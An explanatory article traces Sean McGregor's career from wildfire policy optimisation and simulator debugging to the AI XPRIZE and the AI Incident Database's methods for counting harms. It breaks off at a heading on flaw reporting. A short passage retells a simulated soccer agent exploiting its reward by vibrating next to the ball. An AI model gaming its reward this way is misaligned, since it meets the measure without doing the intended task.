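# Sean McGregor's career, from reinforcement learning for wildfires to AI incident reporting and safety testing

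## Doctoral research at Oregon State on which wildfires to fight

Sean McGregor is a machine learning researcher from San Diego who works on the safety of AI systems. He started the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. According to MIT's profile *Sean McGregor*, he is executive director of the Responsible AI Collaborative, the nonprofit that runs the database, and he leads a group at the industry association MLCommons that develops benchmarks for AI agents. He is also co-founder and lead research engineer of AVERI, a nonprofit that aims to make outside auditing of the most advanced AI "effective and universal", as his co-founder Miles Brundage put it in *The Launch of AVERI*. His doctorate in computer science at Oregon State University concerned whether managers of US national forests should put out a fire started by lightning or let it burn.

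McGregor came to computing through wildlife research. In a 2025 podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Sobering Up on AI Progress w/ Dr. Sean McGregor*, he recalled an undergraduate thesis on how volunteers could help map the distribution of wildlife around the world. It was inspired by the Encyclopedia of Life, a central resource to which everyone contributes data, and the incident database he built later is similar. He then spent a summer in an Oregon forest, doing field work by day and then using a computer lab there to model which moths fed on which plants. He had graduated in 2008, a bad year to look for work, and he applied to only three doctoral programmes, in computer science, natural resources and geography. He chose computer science because he thought he could pick up the rest informally, and because few people in public policy knew how to build computing systems.

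At Oregon State, which has a strong forestry programme, McGregor joined the group of Thomas Dietterich, a senior figure in machine learning. Dietterich's home page lists him among former students and staff. In the first week, Dietterich, his adviser, offered him two projects, one on the distribution of species, which was close to his earlier work, and one on wildfire. McGregor told the podcast that San Diego had no snow days but did have "a fire week", and he chose the wildfire project.

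Fighting a wildfire costs money and leaves fuel for the next one. Letting it burn creates smoke and may destroy timber, but it may also make later fires less severe. Timber companies, home owners and wildlife biologists weigh these outcomes differently, and in the Pacific Northwest of the 1990s their disputes over forest management occasionally turned violent. In *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC*, McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017) proposed that such groups negotiate using a shared simulation. Each group would enter what it valued, get the best policy for those values without a machine learning researcher's help, and see how the forest developed under that policy. The process would be fast enough to complete in one sitting.

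The tools for this come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a program learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward at each step. In the wildfire MDP, the state is the condition of the forest together with the weather and the place where lightning has struck. There are two actions, Suppress and Let Burn. The model moves from one lightning fire to the next until 100 years have passed. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "suppress every fire that starts in the top half of the map". The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward:

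V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(h−1) r_(h−1)]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, h is the planning horizon, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

The formula is standard, but describing the forest at one moment takes some 13 million numbers. The study area, part of the Deschutes National Forest in Oregon, has about a million pixels with 13 variables each. The simulator joins separate models of lightning, weather, fire spread, tree growth and timber harvest.

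### MDPVIS and the search for bugs

Software like this can contain mistakes in many places, and an optimiser tends to exploit them because it searches for whatever earns the most reward. In the 2016 journal article *Interactive visualization for testing Markov Decision Processes*, McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues retold a story from the AI researcher Andrew Ng about a simulated soccer player that received a reward for touching the ball. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. The behaviour alone does not show whether the fault lies in the reward (touching the ball is not the aim of soccer), the physics (no real player can vibrate like that), the way the two interact, or an optimiser that failed to find a better way to play.

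The researchers McGregor's group interviewed had all relied on their own testing tools instead of a general one. So the group built MDPVIS, a web application that can connect to any MDP simulator that can supply a list of its adjustable settings, a batch of simulated histories, a newly optimised policy, and the details of a single state.

The top of the screen has editable numbers for the reward, the simulator and the policy. Changing them brings up buttons for running new simulations or, where it makes sense, optimising a new policy. Histograms below show variables at a chosen moment, and fan charts show the spread of a quantity such as burned area over simulated time, darkest near the median and palest at the extremes. The bottom of the screen shows pictures of individual landscapes. If the user selects only the largest fires in one chart, the other charts show only the same histories.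 A comparison mode subtracts one batch of results from another.

Users test with MDPVIS by forming an expectation and checking for it on the screen. For example, if timber becomes worth billions of dollars, a newly optimised policy should suppress more fires. If nothing changes, there is probably a bug.

The forestry economists in the group found several serious problems the first time they used it:

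- The largest fires had straight edges, because fire was not spreading east or south from the point of ignition. Rectangular timber harvests had masked the odd shape of the smaller ones.
- Two policies that should have faced identical weather faced slightly different weather. The simulator drew its random numbers differently depending on the action, so a manager could in effect choose the weather by trying one policy after another.
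- The economists could easily improve on the "optimised" policies by hand. The likely cause was a division by zero in the optimiser.
- Letting every fire burn earned more than suppressing every fire, the reverse of common practice. Large fires raised the permitted timber harvest, which depended on tree growth, and growth after a large fire was explosive.

The last of these looked like a bug, but the team came to think it was only partly one. After fixing other errors, they found that the harvest hardly responded to the policy unless old growth dominated the landscape, and other simulators of US federal land behaved the same way. If the harvest is the same under every policy, letting fires burn is always the best choice, so the team lacked an interesting problem to optimise.

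McGregor and colleagues fairly called this case study anecdotal evidence. The testers were co-authors, the student who had programmed MDPVIS sat with them, and nobody measured how long they would have taken to find the same bugs without MDPVIS. A smaller discovery is in some ways better evidence, because the bug was in other people's code. The team connected MDPVIS to a widely used research library's version of Mountain Car, a standard practice problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. The fan chart showed no variation between runs even with the random noise switched on, because a mismatch in capital letters had kept the noise setting from taking effect. The library's maintainers accepted the team's fix a day after receiving it.

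### A fast substitute for a slow simulator

MDPVIS did not make the simulations faster. Simulating one century took up to seven hours, and chance affects fires so much that a single run is a poor guide to how well a policy works. McGregor's group settled on 30 runs per policy, so one query could take 210 hours, or almost nine days.

The group therefore needed a surrogate model, a fast approximation that stands in for a slow simulator. McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017), in *Factoring Exogenous State for Model-Free Monte Carlo*, decided against writing a quicker simulator, since validating it could easily have eaten up the time saved. Fitting equations to the old simulator's output would have been a major modelling project too. They chose Model-Free Monte Carlo, a method from Raphael Fonteneau and colleagues that reuses pieces of old simulations:

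1. Run the slow simulator under a range of "seed" policies and store every step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
2. To try out a new policy, begin at the starting state and look up the action that the policy gives there.
3. Search the database for the record whose state and action are nearest to the current ones, by some measure of distance.
4. Take the reward and next state from that record as if the simulator had just produced them, and delete the record so that it cannot come up again.
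5. Carry on from the new state until the century ends. Build as many such histories as the query needs, and average their total rewards.

Each history is made of real simulated steps, joined where they nearly match. This works when a few variables describe the state but breaks down when there are many, because distances become less informative about which steps match and the amount of data needed to guarantee a close match grows exponentially. If ten values cover one variable well enough, two variables require a hundred combinations and ten variables require ten billion.

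The way out was to notice that some variables need no matching at all. In the simulator, the weather during a fire and the place where lightning strikes do not depend on the state of the forest, on earlier decisions or on their own past values. If x stands for the forest, w for weather and ignition, a for the action, and a prime for the next step, then

Pr(x′, w′ | x, w, a) = Pr(w′) · Pr(x′ | x, w, a)

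The new version, MFMCi (the "i" stands for "independencies"), matches records only by how similar their forests are. It takes the weather and ignition from the matching record, checks what the new policy would do under those conditions, and moves to the recorded outcome. The recorded weather is as good a random draw as any other, so using it doesn't change the probabilities.

The new policy may let a fire burn where the seed policy suppressed it, and then the database has no outcome for burning. Skipping ahead to a record with the right action biases the result, because policies choose actions partly by the weather and the skipping therefore favours some kinds of weather over others. The remedy was to simulate both actions at every fire while building the database.

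To describe the forest, McGregor and colleagues replaced millions of pixel values with seven summary measures, such as canopy height and the number of pixels with high fuel. They also included the year and weighted it very heavily, so that a record from year 40 could only follow one from year 39.

The group built the database from 360 seed policies, simulating one century for each. At seven hours per simulation, this takes up to 2,520 hours, or 105 days, and simulating both actions at every fire adds more time. But the group had to run these simulations only once, and separate computers can share the runs. Twelve 30-run queries on the full simulator would take the same 2,520 hours, and an optimiser needs many more than twelve queries.

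The seed policies all came from one family, which based its decisions on fuel dryness and the date. To test how well the surrogate generalized, the team picked one target policy from that family and one from each of two others, ran the full simulator 30 times for each, and compared the medians of 20 variables over time. Every method did well on the target from the seed family, even drawing stored histories at random, so that test shows little. A more revealing target suppressed fires in the top half of the map and let the rest burn. On that policy, the original method did not improve as the database grew, while MFMCi's error fell quickly. The third target suppressed all fires once enough fuel had built up. The version without the bias remedy did better on this one, because matching on actions switched it from a history of burning to a history of suppression at about the right time.

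The evaluation covered only three target policies and scored only medians. This is a limitation because rare, enormous fires matter a great deal, and a surrogate could match every median while getting those fires wrong. The team also proved a bound on the method's error, which tightens as the nearest matches get closer. However, the theory assumes a database that covers every possible state and action, and the team acknowledged that no wildfire database could. Dietterich pursued the central idea after the project. He and George Trimponias studied how to detect and remove variables that a policy cannot influence, and reported dramatic speedups in reinforcement learning.

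### Four constituencies, four best policies

The fast surrogate let the group search for good policies. They wanted rules that a forest manager could read, so they wrote each policy as a decision tree with a fixed order of questions. The questions were whether rain or snow would put the fire out within eight days, how much of the landscape was heavy with fuel, how dry conditions were, and whether the date was close to the start or end of the fire season. On the advice of land managers, the group kept the eight-day limit fixed. The search could adjust the other 14 thresholds, of which two were for fuel, four for dryness and eight for the date.

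A small change in a threshold may do nothing or may flip many decisions at once, so methods that climb a smooth slope towards better values get little purchase. The group used SMAC, an existing algorithm that treats the thing it optimises as a black box. SMAC keeps a running guess of how well any set of thresholds θ would perform, averaged over an ensemble of regression trees, and the disagreement within the ensemble serves as a measure of uncertainty. Its choice of what to try next rests on expected improvement:

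EI(θ) = σ[z·Φ(z) + φ(z)], with z = (μ − f_max)/σ

Here μ is the predicted value of θ, σ is the uncertainty, f_max is the best value so far, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal curve. A candidate scores well if its predicted value is high or very uncertain. (SMAC itself uses the square of the improvement, which gives more weight to candidates with a small chance of a large improvement.) In each round, the search tried five high-scoring candidates and five random ones, with 30 surrogate histories for each.

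The reward could include five components: firefighting costs, timber harvest, closeness to an official target for restoring the vegetation, smoky days, and how well the forest suited hikers and campers. The group combined them into reward functions for four constituencies. "Timber" counted only the harvest and the cost of protecting it. "Home owner" counted only air quality and recreation. "Politics" represented a decision maker who does not have to pay for firefighting, and "composite" added all five components without weights.

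The best policies for politics, timber and the composite let most fires burn. Ecological restoration drove this result for politics, and larger harvests drove it for timber. McGregor and colleagues concluded that the two interests largely coincide, despite the region's history of "Timber Wars". Home owners want both clean air and good recreation, and these wishes conflict. Avoiding smoke favours suppressing every fire, but hikers and campers prefer old, widely spaced ponderosa pines, which need frequent small fires to clear the undergrowth between them. SMAC's best policy for home owners suppressed about 80% of fires.

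All these values came from the surrogate, so the group ran each optimised policy at least 50 times on the full simulator, along with the two crude rules of suppressing every fire and letting every fire burn. The surrogate's estimates were too high in every case, as one should expect, because an optimiser working with noisy estimates favours policies whose estimates are too high by chance. The estimates did fall within the interquartile range of the full simulations, which holds the middle half of the results, and the group took this as confirmation that the surrogate was accurate. This is a lenient test, because the range reflects how much single centuries differ from one another. Where they differ a lot, an estimate of the average can be far off and still fall within the range.

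Fifty runs were also generally too few to show which policy was best. The optimised policy clearly beat the alternatives only for home owners. For the other three constituencies, there is little evidence that it was better than a crude rule, and the policies SMAC found were already close to the crude rule of letting every fire burn. The group described the work as the first successful optimisation of wildfire policy using a full-fidelity simulation. The work does show that the search can run at interactive speed.

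Years later, McGregor summed up his doctorate as "It's complicated". He told Into AI Safety that there is no right answer for a particular fire, because people differ in the risks they accept and in what they want from the land. He had started with a bravado common in computing, thinking he would solve wildfire, and ended up with an interface for exploring trade-offs. A user who does not care about smoke can set its weight to zero, which very often changes the best policy.

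McGregor also worried about who might use the surrogate. In the 2017 papers, the group looked forward to adoption, and its forestry partners planned to use the surrogate in their own analysis. But when he explained the research, people would tell him how they meant to use it, and often they had missed the point or wanted something the underlying "spaghetti code" could not support. He feared learning one day that a land manager had followed his wildfire assistant and ended up with a charred landscape. The worry was reasonable, because an early version of the simulator had let managers pick their weather, and its developers discovered this only by looking at the charts. He came to think that making such a tool safe to hand over takes far more time and attention than one doctorate allows.

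## After the doctorate: the AI XPRIZE, Syntiant and the founding of the AI Incident Database

Shortly before McGregor defended his thesis in 2017, he moved to Orange County, California, for an internship. He told Into AI Safety that on his first day, someone from human resources said there was no position for him. He later learned that the company was cutting all its contingent positions. He had a lease and no job, so he took some teaching work and started consulting. His first big role was technical lead of the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a competition organised by the XPRIZE Foundation.

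### Ranking projects that have little in common

The prize offered $5 million to teams that used AI on a serious problem for humanity. Each team chose its own challenge, in healthcare, energy, education or any other field, and had about four years to make progress on it. According to XPRIZE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, solving a "grand challenge" should have the potential to improve millions of lives. IBM sponsored the competition, but teams earned no points for using its Watson software.

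XPRIZE's original guidelines listed seven criteria. Most were about how well the technology worked, how new it was and how much difference it could make. The last was whether a team had looked for ethical problems in its own system and dealt with them. By the end there were four, which XPRIZE's *AI to solve global issues* lists as technical impact, evidence of real-world impact, the scope for that impact to grow, and "ethics and safety".

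The 148 teams began competing in 2017, and the first round of judging left 59. Ten semifinalists presented their work in New York in February 2020. The final moved online because of the pandemic, and in June 2021 a jury gave the $3 million grand prize to Zzapp Malaria, from Tel Aviv. Aifred Health won $1 million and Marinus Analytics $500,000. Zzapp's system uses satellite and terrain data to find malaria hotspots and directs field workers with a map on their phones. It updates its advice using the workers' water samples and trap results. According to XPRIZE's *Deep Tech + Exploration*, the system has protected more than a million people and is twice as cost-effective as handing out bed nets in urban and semi-urban areas, though these figures come from the organisation that awarded the prize.

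The best-documented part of McGregor's own work is JointReview, a tool for combining the opinions of more than 30 judges. McGregor (2022) described it in *Participation Interfaces for Human-Centered AI*. The judges ranked the teams instead of scoring them, which avoids the problem that one judge's seven out of ten may be another's nine. The resulting table of comparisons had many gaps, and the program searched for the overall order that best fitted it. The fit was worse each time the overall order reversed a judge's ranking of two teams.

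A small panel then adjusted the computed ranking of 27 submissions by dragging rows up or down. The penalty scores changed after every move, so the panel could see when it was going against the absent judges. It advanced most, but not all, of the teams the algorithm had picked.

This resembles McGregor's wildfire tool, in which users changed the value of timber or clean air and saw how the best policy changed. He called both tools "participation interfaces" and argued that political questions need a political process, which software can support. He acknowledged that such an interface doesn't settle who gets to decide. With JointReview, the small panel made the final decision. McGregor did not compare its choices with those of a panel working without the tool, so the case shows that judges could use JointReview, but not whether it improved their decisions.

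The competition also had "Red Judges", who mentored the teams while representing society's interests in the reviews. McGregor called this a challenging task, understandably, since a mentor usually wants the team to do well.

In 2023 he argued that governments should foster an environment in which companies "are forced to undergo the sort of self-examination required by the prize", according to UL Research Institutes' *A Scaled Multiyear Responsible AI Impact Assessment*. Compulsion matters because the contestants accepted scrutiny for a chance at $3 million, and a company selling an ordinary product has no such incentive.

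### Neural networks on a battery

During the same years, McGregor worked for Syntiant, a chip startup founded by former Broadcom executives. Syntiant makes hardware for edge machine learning, which means running a trained model on the device that collects the data instead of sending the data to a server. A typical use is a headset or speaker that listens all day for one spoken command and so has to run a neural network continuously without draining its battery.

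Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and adding up the results. On an ordinary chip, fetching the weights from memory can take more energy than the arithmetic itself. According to EvoNexus' *Syntiant*, an early profile of the company, its plan was to store the model in flash memory and compute there as well. In an analog design of this kind, each memory cell's conductance G stands for a weight and each input arrives as a voltage V. The current through a cell is G × V, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up, so the wire carries

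I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

which is the sum the network needs. The survey *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the low power use of Syntiant's chips to storing and processing the network's layers on the chip.

*Hardware Aware Training for Efficient Keyword Spotting* (2020), which proposes a rival design, lists a Syntiant chip as recognising spoken keywords with 94% accuracy on 170 microwatts. A 0.6 watt-hour coin battery could power the chip alone for almost five months. The rival design was slightly more accurate and, by its designers' own calculation, at least 16 times as efficient.

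Little is public about what McGregor built at Syntiant. His XPRIZE staff biography says that he developed neural networks for very low-power analog processors, and AI Talk's *Sean McGregor on the AI Incident Database and the AI XPRIZE* (2021) calls him the company's machine learning architect. These descriptions don't show which of his models, if any, ended up in products.

McGregor, Dhuri and colleagues spent six weeks at NASA's Frontier Development Lab building software for predicting solar flares from satellite images with deep learning, but ran out of time to refine the neural networks. They described the work in *FlareNet* (2017).

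### A spreadsheet and a name

McGregor also represented the XPRIZE Foundation at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit funded by technology companies, with a board split between corporate partners and civil society groups. He served on two of its working groups, which dealt with safety incidents and ethical failures. The AI Incident Database (AIID) began in late 2018 as what he later called "a humble spreadsheet" of things that had gone wrong with AI.

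The entries needed a name. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US standards agency NIST, went through the candidates he had rejected:

- "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" leave out harm that somebody intended, such as a fraud carried out with a cloned voice.
- "Vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" are "not event-y". They describe something that could go wrong, and he wanted to record things that had happened.
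- "Misuse", "crash", "recall" and "catastrophe" are too specific.

The AI Incident Database defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Because the harm need only be alleged and the system only implicated, the database can include an incident before anyone has established what happened or who was at fault.

The AIID uses the word "incident" more broadly than aviation does. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an incident is an event that makes an accident much more likely. If the crew quickly puts out a small cockpit fire, that is an incident. If the fire burns them, it is an accident. The AIID calls both kinds of event incidents, along with deliberate abuse. This made it easy to start collecting them, but a count of "AI incidents" therefore mixes very different things.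 In the 2026 talk, McGregor advised people to specify which type of incident they mean.

### The argument from aviation and software security

In late 2020, McGregor (2020) made the case for the database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, arguing that companies kept making the same mistakes because AI had no collective memory of its failures. A few people, including Catherine Olsson, Patrick Hall and Charlie Pownall, kept lists of failures in online documents, and many of their entries went into the AIID. But developers had to page through links to find out what had gone wrong with systems like their own, and each list reflected one person's view of what mattered.

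McGregor first modeled the AIID on aviation safety reporting. US investigators publish a database of accidents and incidents that anyone can search by details such as aircraft, weather and phase of flight, with a written account of each case. McGregor cited an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 and credited part of it to this "continual self-examination". It is hard to say how large a part, because aircraft and pilot training improved over the same decades. The AIID also began with weaker evidence than aviation records, which draw on flight data and expert investigations. Its first sources were articles from the popular, trade and academic press.

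The other model was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known software weakness a number and held 141,076 entries at the time. The numbers let people in different companies and industries be sure they are discussing the same problem, and others can build on them, for example by scoring how severe each weakness is. McGregor wanted the same for AI, except that AIID entries would describe events rather than weaknesses that may never have hurt anyone.

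He thought AI differed from aviation mainly in the range of settings where it is used. Aviation accidents happen in a well-defined context, so the designers of a database know in advance which facts to record. An AI system might recommend videos, drive a car or screen job applicants. Nobody can design a form that will suit every future failure, so the AIID had to be easy to extend.

### One number, many reports

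The AIID is built from incident reports, usually news articles, which it stores in full. Reports about the same event share an incident number. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports in 2020. McGregor argued for keeping them all because people disagreed about how far the technology or human factors caused the crashes, and readers could compare their accounts. More articles also contain a wider range of words, so people searching in their own vocabulary are more likely to find the incident. He also treated the number of reports as a rough measure of public interest, noting that heavily reported incidents tend to be more damaging, more sensational, or both.

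Incidents had no official titles at first, because descriptions change as more facts emerge and McGregor expected companies and campaigners in the Partnership to struggle to agree on them. He had seen a similar disagreement in 2018, when a working group briefly considered endorsing a Google competition meant to reduce bias in image recognition. Some members doubted that anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people, and the group could not endorse it. Incidents were later given titles, and in McGregor's 2026 slides, incident 6 is "Microsoft's TayBot Allegedly Posts Racist, Sexist, and Anti-Semitic Content to Twitter".

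The same disagreements shaped how the database classified incidents. The AIID recorded factual details for every report, such as its publication date, authors and source, but left judgments about the kind of harm to outside groups, each with its own taxonomy and label prefix. A fairness organisation could tag an incident "Fairness:RacialBias" while a consultancy tagged it "Industry:Policing", and users could filter by either or both. McGregor hoped that the taxonomies would compete and that people would adopt the useful ones. The Partnership therefore didn't have to choose a single scheme, but the quality of the classification would depend on the work of volunteers and partners. The taxonomies shown in the paper were still a mock-up.

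The database's search already worked. In the paper's best example, a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation searches for "translate" and gets 40 reports. Some concern incident 72, in which software translated a user's "good morning" post as "attack them" and the user was arrested. The officer learns from the reports and analyses that no technical fix can rule out such a mistake, but that the company can reduce the risk by, for instance, clearly marking the text as a machine translation. A warning label is easy to add before launch, and the officer can now show the incident to colleagues who think the label is unnecessary. McGregor considered persuading people this way one of the database's main uses, since a company that has seen the record can no longer claim ignorance.

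He had other users in mind too. A product manager planning video recommendations for children could find incident 1, in which YouTube Kids suggested inappropriate videos, and write requirements to prevent a repeat. An engineer working on self-driving cars could learn from incident 36 to test for pictures of people, which they might not otherwise think to do. In that incident, a camera system in China publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking after it detected her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus. Researchers could cite incidents by number and look for patterns across them. A search for "policing" found 14 incidents, but because the collection is built from press coverage, it can't show by itself whether such incidents are becoming more common or journalists are writing about them more.

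The bus illustrates a point McGregor made in *Fighting Fire with ML, the AI Incident Database, and Why Design Matters*, an episode of the podcast Experiencing Data. He thought that designing with users in mind would prevent many of the incidents in the database, but that even careful designers can't foresee everything. He said AI systems were "tremendously bad" at open-ended settings, where they encounter things their developers never planned for. A record of past incidents helps designers anticipate some of the problems they would not have imagined.

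The Partnership on AI sponsored the work, and the AIID held more than 1,000 incident reports at its public launch in late 2020. Anyone could submit a report, and a leaderboard credited the people who submitted the most. Large accounting firms, consultancies, law firms and research institutes had asked about collaborating before the launch. McGregor hoped that a wider community would eventually take over owning and maintaining the database from its small team.

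## Running the database and reporting AI flaws, 2021 to 2026

After its first years with the Partnership on AI, the AI Incident Database moved to its own nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. McGregor wrote in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), an essay on the database's blog, that the founders picked the name to show that they expected others to join. The database's *About* page lists three voting directors: Patrick Hall of George Washington University, Heather Frase, a specialist in testing AI, and Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University. McGregor is executive director, a post that Neama Dadkhahnikoo and Scott Cambo have also held, but he has no vote on the board. The Digital Safety Research Institute, which he helped start at UL Research Institutes, supports the project with engineers.

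The daily work still depends on very few people. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions from 123 named contributors and an unknown number of anonymous ones. The database's leaderboard credits 3,336 submissions to Daniel Atherton, the lead editor. Atherton has a doctorate in English and teaches at Georgetown University. What he reads therefore strongly affects what the database contains.

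The collection has grown quickly. It held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By 13 October 2025 it had 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The title of McGregor's NIST talk in May 2026 gave the number of reports as 6,173. Totals seem to vary with the method of counting, since Mengesha and colleagues used a snapshot with 6,787 reports on 1,405 incidents. In late September 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Welcome* page displayed incident 1697, but that number is an identifier, and the number of incidents is probably a little lower.

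### From submission to entry

Most submissions are news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Contributors usually come across an article and send it in, though a few set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to find cases in other languages. An editor decides whether the article meets the database's definition of an incident and, if so, files it under an existing incident number or a new one. Uber's self-driving cars running red lights counted as an incident even though the harm was only a near miss. Harms that have not yet occurred go into a separate category, "issues", which the editors planned to align with the more common term "hazards".

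The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor that relies on software. A news service groups articles into events, and a language model sorts the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents in it when the AIID had 1,460. However, the software handles articles in four-day windows, so it can count a follow-up story published months later as a second incident. When the researchers searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm in 2025, they got 77 matches. Only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

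Human editors can remove duplicates, but Paeth and colleagues describe harder problems. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm has no obvious end, because many children went into foster care. The editors also had to decide whether to record one incident or one for each family. The AIID lists the scandal as one incident, so a simple count gives it the same weight as a single offensive translation.

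Products with millions of users raise the same problem. A chatbot that rarely makes things up can still mislead thousands of people in much the same way. McGregor and two colleagues had proposed recording such cases as "variants" of a known incident if they share its causes, involve the same system and produce similar harms. Some harms have no identifiable victim. In Incident 348, YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud mostly to people who already doubted the result. The AIID includes such cases, but the editors consider them the hardest to analyse and compare.

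Facts about an incident are often missing. Journalists rarely learn which model a company used or how the company set it up, and the company may not have kept the logs. Nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues argue that these gaps would persist even if the law required companies to report, and that investigators in aviation and cybersecurity manage despite similar gaps.

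The competing taxonomies McGregor had hoped for in 2020 appeared, but by 2024 the two main ones each covered less than a third of the incidents. One, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harms such as injuries from intangible ones such as violations of rights. Its annotators still disagreed somewhat after several rounds of clarifying the definitions. The other, by Nikiforos Pittaras and McGregor, records a system's goal, its method and the technical cause of its failure, and marks each judgment as known or only possible. It fits poorly when the technology worked as intended, as in deepfake fraud. Language models have since taken over much of the labelling. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* page describes a system that rates every AIID incident on 13 kinds of harm, with ratings that match experts' about as well as two experts' ratings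 match each other.

### What the counts cannot show

Better labels do not fix the main weakness of the data, which is that most of it comes from the news. The number of incidents in the database depends on three things:

N = E × h × p

Here E is exposure, or how much people use the systems, h is the number of harmful events per unit of use, and p is the share of those events that reaches the database. Atherton counted 108 incident numbers added to the AIID between November 2025 and January 2026, and 148 between May and July 2026. This 37% increase could come from more dangerous systems, more use, more press coverage or more active editors.

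The share p also differs greatly between kinds of harm. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and tell someone who will publish it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The credit-scoring case may never appear in any database.

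In February 2026, Atherton wrote on the AIID's blog that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. In April, Abraham, McGregor and colleagues treated the Guardian's story as a warning, because an informal blog post had acquired the authority of a study. McGregor's June essay lists the same story among the database's achievements.

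Their paper borrows from public health, where officials had to act on incomplete case counts during the COVID-19 pandemic. It sorts each type of incident into one of six phases: no evidence of incidents, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, or rare and mitigated. Each phase has a suggested response, ranging from watching for early signs to mandatory reporting and audits. The statistical method corrects for late reports, divides by exposure where data exist, and adjusts for media attention before assigning a phase to each month.

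Self-driving cars allow a check on this method, because California requires companies testing them to report collisions within ten days. If the AIID's counts tracked the underlying events, they should rise and fall with the state's. They hardly do. The correlation was 0.12, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and allowing for delays in the news raised it only to 0.20. Phases computed from the two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, comes to

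κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Abraham and colleagues concluded that experts should decide the phase, using the data as one input. To demonstrate this, they read the AIID's reports on self-driving cars in California, excluded Tesla because its cars had human supervisors, and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's exit after an accident in 2023. Their case for experts is much weaker than their case against the automatic method, because no independent panel took part and the team had already analysed the state's figures. They acknowledged that their turning points mark changes in how many cars were on the road, which may be a poor measure of how dangerous each car was.

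For deepfakes, there is no official count to check against. The team estimated exposure from the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is a weak substitute for actual use. They found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. Under their six-phase rules, the period since then was "endemic mitigated". They changed this to "unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level. The new label may well be right, but it is based on the team's judgment rather than the data.

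### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues, again including McGregor, try only to determine whether a particular harm is growing faster or slower than people's exposure to it. An analyst first writes a question specifying who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm (H) and exposure (E) for two periods and compares harm per exposure (H/E). The harm is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per exposure falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls but harm per exposure rises, and "receding" if both fall. If the evidence is too weak, the analyst should leave the harm unclassified.

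For self-driving cars, the harm figures come from crash reports that US law requires, and the mileage is an estimate.

| Year | Reported crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 537 | about 57 million | 9.42 |
| 2025 | 1,021 | about 187 million | 5.46 |

Self-driving car crashes rose by a factor of 1.9 in 2025, but miles driven rose by a factor of 3.3, so crashes per mile fell by about 42%. A newspaper could truthfully report that crashes had almost doubled, even though each mile had become safer. This change falls in the "mitigating" category, although more people were harmed or lost property.

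The mileage for 2025 is the least reliable figure. Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated it from Waymo's announcements and two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. If the 2024 figures are correct, the crash rate still fell in 2025 unless the true mileage was about 108 million miles or less, far below the estimate. The figures don't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers, which would require a comparison with ordinary traffic on similar roads.

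The paper's main example, chatbots and self-harm, has weaker evidence behind it. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively. The share of bad responses therefore fell from 60% to 33%, so this harm too counts as "mitigating". However, both percentages come from OpenAI's grading of its own models, which the team applied to every other company's chatbots. The apparent improvement therefore depends on that grading being accurate and on competitors having improved at the same pace. The AIID had 12 matching entries for 2025, which shows how little of this harm reaches the news.

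Deliberate harm is even harder to classify, because attackers do not report how often they try. The team could not classify deepfake scams or AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms.

### Reporting flaws before they cause harm

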